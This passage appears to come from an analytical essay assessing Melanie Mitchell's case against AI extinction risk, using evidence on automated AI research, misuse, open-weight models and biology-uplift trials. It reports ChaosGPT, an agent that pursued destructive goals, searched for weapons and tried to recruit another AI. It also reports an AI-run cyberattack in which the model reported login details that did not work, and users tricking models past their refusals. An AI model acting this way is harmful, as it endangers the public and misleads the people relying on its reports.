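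Unevenness does make long plans fragile. If a plan has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only about 13% of the time. But at 99.9% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability removes most of the protection. Agents can also notice mistakes and try again.

As AI spreads, there may be more attempts to cause harm with it, but the extra attempts matter less if every copy of a model has the same blind spot, because they may all fail at the same step. This is less of a limit if attackers use many different models or make up for the blind spot themselves.

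Uneven abilities make serious accidents more likely, because an owner who watches an AI solve a very hard problem will naturally trust it with an easier, related one, where it can fail. The same unevenness makes a long, deliberate campaign of destruction less likely to succeed. Extinction would probably require such a campaign, so for now this supports Mitchell's case against extinction.

### Can AI make itself more intelligent?

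Uneven abilities would offer little protection for long if a system could repair its own weaknesses. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own software, uses its greater ability to improve it again, and so on. Mitchell doubts that this could multiply a machine's intelligence many times over. She writes that if intelligence is a complex integration of abilities supported by society and culture, a system's "intelligence" level probably won't have seamless access to its "software" level, just as people can't easily re-engineer their brains.

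Mitchell took this idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom she quoted in 2019. Hofstadter asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered, "perhaps not". Your neurons perform elaborate calculations, but you can't use them directly to add up your grocery bill. His guess has held up rather well. A language model runs on chips that do trillions of calculations a second, and it can still get a long multiplication wrong unless it uses a calculator.

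But an AI can improve AI without looking inside its own mind. A model's weights are a file, so an agent with a command line can write a training program and run it on a copy, just as human engineers do. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained other models on its own. It improved their scores for all ten kinds of alignment failure in the study without making them less capable. The evidence is benchmark scores, so Mitchell's complaints about benchmarks apply, but Claude did alter models despite the barrier between thought and hardware. Mitchell also notes that external tools such as computers and libraries have made people collectively smarter.

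In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a wider measure, which IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports in detail. The company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal records, and Claude graded AI's part in them on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, meaning it completed most of a task from general instructions while people supervised, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

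The research organisation METR examined the question with access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. METR also reports there that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

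These figures are strong evidence that machines can do a lot to improve machines. They don't show that a system can raise its own intelligence at will, since people still supervise the work and training a leading model takes enormous computing power. Someone with a downloaded model and a few rented chips could alter the model's behavior but couldn't run a frontier laboratory. Runaway improvement is therefore more likely to begin inside a large company than with one of the many owners in the proliferation argument. Those owners would be affected later if faster research sped up improvements in the models they can download.

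## Could people use widespread AI to cause a catastrophe?

Mitchell told The Hub in 2023 that the bad actor scenario was "the only plausible one" among her opponents' arguments. In that scenario a person supplies the destructive goal, so the AI needs no desires of its own. But she denied that the scenario threatens human existence.

According to Video Highlight's summary of Mitchell's opening statement, one of her reasons for doubt was that a terrorist group could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, because information on making weapons is already available online. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a good AI model can often answer follow-up questions and find the mistake in a failed attempt, which a web page can't do. In her favor, if instructions have been online for years and attacks on a catastrophic scale are still very rare, a shortage of information probably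 isn't what has been stopping people.

She also doubted that AI gives people any uniquely powerful new means of destruction. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* describes her as holding that AI "will not make already existing threats much worse". But the proliferation argument only requires AI to make familiar kinds of weapons easier to develop. Tegmark told The Hub that AI could do a year's worth of research in nine hours, and that someone could ask it to develop a bioweapon.

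Her remaining reason, and the most important, is that an attack would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology.

### Regulation and the comparison with gene editing

Mitchell expects governments to add to those layers, as she thinks they have done with gene editing. She told Griffiths she was "very optimistic" about their efforts on AI. When he added that AI companies were asking for regulation, she replied that they sometimes lobby against it too.

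Tegmark praised biologists for supporting a ban on biological weapons in the 1970s and called AI a "total wild west" by comparison. So he and Mitchell both admire biology's rules, but they disagree about whether AI will get similar ones in time.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that harmful gene editing takes a laboratory, materials and trained people, all of which authorities and suppliers can check, while copying an open-weight model takes only a download. Rules therefore have to apply to the few companies able to train the most powerful models, before they publish the weights.

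Three years later, her optimism looks premature. Veiga reported in September 2026 that governments were struggling to keep up and that countries were making their own laws piecemeal, some of which conflict. The Trump administration, at first reluctant to regulate AI, had become more eager to reduce cybersecurity risks.

### How much protection do layers give?

Mitchell has never put numbers on the layers argument, so the ones here are invented to show how it works. Suppose an attacker must get past five barriers, such as acquiring the skill, obtaining materials and avoiding the police, and has a 10% chance of passing each one. If the barriers are independent, an attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 attempts under these and other assumptions.

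| Assumption | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at each barrier | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| AI raises the chance to 20% at every barrier | 1 in 3,125 | about 27% |
| AI removes one barrier completely and doesn't affect the others | 1 in 10,000 | about 10% |
| AI raises the chance to 20% everywhere, then defenders bring two barriers back to 10% | 1 in 12,500 | about 8% |
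| 10% at each barrier for most attackers, but one in a hundred has a 50% chance at each | 1 in 32 for the skilled few | about 28% |

The first row shows Mitchell's argument at its strongest, since five barriers that each let some attackers through together stop almost all of them. But modest help at each barrier also multiplies. Doubling an attacker's chance of getting past each one makes success 32 times as likely, which is worse than removing one barrier entirely. If proliferation also raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000, the chance of at least one success would be about 96%.

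Defenders benefit from the multiplication too. LeCun told The Hub that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad actors and will have more powerful AI. If they used it to bring all five barriers back to 10%, the risk would return to 1%. He may be too confident, because an attacker needs only one weak spot and can choose when to strike, while many people who run hospitals or water systems are slow to install even ordinary software updates.

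The last row drops the assumption that the barriers are independent. The average attacker's chance of passing the first barrier barely changes, from 10% to 10.4%, but an attacker skilled enough to pass one barrier will probably pass the next as well. Nearly all the risk then comes from ten skilled attackers among the thousand. Barriers can also fail together for other reasons. For instance, a cyberattack that brings down communications would slow both the police and the medical response.

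Even a success in this example would not necessarily be existential. The Toronto debaters discussed whether a disaster that killed 1% of humanity, some 80 million people, would count as existential, and it might not. So Mitchell could accept the 27% figure and still oppose the motion.

### What attackers have done with AI

In April 2023, before Mitchell went on stage in Toronto, an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and gave it five goals, which included destroying humanity and establishing global dominance. It used Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused, and it achieved none of its goals.

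ChaosGPT was probably a stunt, and it is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do. But it does support Bengio's view of people, because somebody tried this within a few weeks of such agents becoming freely available, if only to see what would happen.

By 2025 attackers with serious aims were using agents. Veiga recounts that hackers used Anthropic's AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. According to Veiga, Anthropic thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely behind it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that its model had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people intervening at a handful of decision points, and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also reported login details that didn't work, which is the kind of uneven performance Mitchell would expect.

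This case considerably weakens her 2023 doubts about autonomy. It is weaker evidence against her claim that AI adds no uniquely new power, because state hackers were breaking into companies long before language models existed, and AI mostly saved them labour. But the proliferation argument is about people who could not have mounted such an attack before, and the saved labour may make one possible for them.

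Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers a wider range of misuse. According to Veiga, the company blocked people trying to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. It said its latest models had stronger safeguards on biological research, and warned that the risks would grow as models became more capable unless developers and defenders acted. The report is good evidence that people attempt such misuse, but it can't show how many would have succeeded, and it covers only the attempts that Anthropic noticed.

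### When anyone can download the model

Anthropic could block these users because its models run on computers it controls. The maker of an open-weight model can rely only on protections inside the model, which users may be able to train away. Mitchell herself notes in The Yale Review that users can easily trick AI systems into providing dangerous information, even when the systems have been trained extensively to refuse. This weakness is an example of jagged intelligence that helps attackers.

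In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore become available to everyone fairly soon. The delay still has some value, because defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to make one of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, safer by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later the model led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka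 reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

A hacking test doesn't show whether the model could break into a defended network, and most people who download the model will use it for ordinary work. But this kind of filtering is one of the few safeguards that users can't switch off, and its effect here was much smaller than that of general progress in ability.

### Does AI help novices with dangerous biology?

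Biology matters more than hacking for an existential threat, since a disease can spread by itself. The largest public experiment on the subject, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gives Mitchell some support. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet only (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks modeled on the steps of producing a virus.

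Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, though the AI group got further on most intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial had too few completions to show how much, if at all, the models of mid-2025 help. The interval includes both no benefit and the doubling that turned a 1% risk into 27% in the example above, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

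Those models are now old, and they contributed to the poor results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, while models from 2026 are more accurate. So lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory.

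AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The likelihood of a real attack may not rise in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold improvement in a future laboratory trial to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A doubling would still be alarming, but the forecasters apparently think, like Mitchell, that laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

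Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus with help from either its own model, Beam, or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because Reflection also says that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and a trial like this can easily miss a real effect.

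### Resilience or nonproliferation

If lack of laboratory experience is becoming a weaker barrier to attacks, the other barriers have to be strengthened or the models kept out of attackers' hands. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer strengthening the other barriers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in control. They favor resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal in this sense.

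Nonproliferation means restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think these restrictions are hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. They also think the restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everybody. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A mail filter or a bank can check where a persuasive email came from and what it asks for, but the AI that writes it often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud.

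Mitchell's views are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. She and Narayanan gave a joint public lecture at Princeton, which they published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, and she discusses the idea of AI as normal technology favourably in The Yale Review. But in her layers argument she uses resilience to explain why a catastrophe is unlikely, whereas they treat it as something that governments need to build. Their view is hard to reconcile with much confidence that existing layers are enough.

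Their approach fits open-weight models well, because restrictions come too late for a model that is already public. It fits a new disease less well. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but if a society responds to an epidemic only after it begins, many people will die before a vaccine is ready. Slowing the spread of the rare abilities that could cause harm on that scale would give defenders time to prepare, and a government can do this while investing in resilience.

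### Present harms and the diversion claim

Mitchell would rather governments focus on other dangers. She told The Hub that AI could magnify disinformation in an already polarized society, magnify biases and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of these dangers is existential. In Toronto she added job losses to the list. However, she distrusts the more dramatic forecasts about jobs, arguing that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. In The Yale Review she recalls that Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and that ten years later there is a shortage of them.

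In her conversation with Riley, she emphasised misplaced trust, including people's habit of letting AI think for them. She also said that the American military funded most AI research in earlier decades, when researchers worried mainly about autonomous weapons, and that this worry has recently returned. Military use overlaps somewhat with the proliferation argument, since an autonomous weapon is a machine somebody deliberately built to destroy things.

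Mitchell claims that talk of extinction diverts attention from such problems. *Nature* made a similar case that month in an editorial calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" (discussed in *Big bang, low bar*). *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent, and that a "rogue human" with AI's help will be able to do the same harm as a rogue AI, much sooner. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also puts present harms first, and adds that a rogue superintelligence would run into many physical limits.

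The obvious reply is that a society can work on more than one problem, as it does with cancer and road accidents. Legislators' time and foundations' money are limited, so there are still real trade-offs. But whether time spent on extinction risk is wasted depends on how likely extinction is, which was the question in dispute, and someone who puts the risk at 5% will not accept that worrying about it is a diversion.

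Parts of the claim can be tested. Swoboda and colleagues break it into steps and ask whether talk of existential risk caused the alleged effects, such as more hype and investment, and whether these effects would draw attention away from present harms. As a simpler explanation, they suggest that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more concern about existential risk.

The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much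 they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones. One result in the second experiment fit Mitchell's view, as people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

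These experiments are strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or disinformation. But they can't show how years of such coverage affect the people who set budgets and write laws, and Mitchell's complaint to Riley was about politicians. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators are still an open question.
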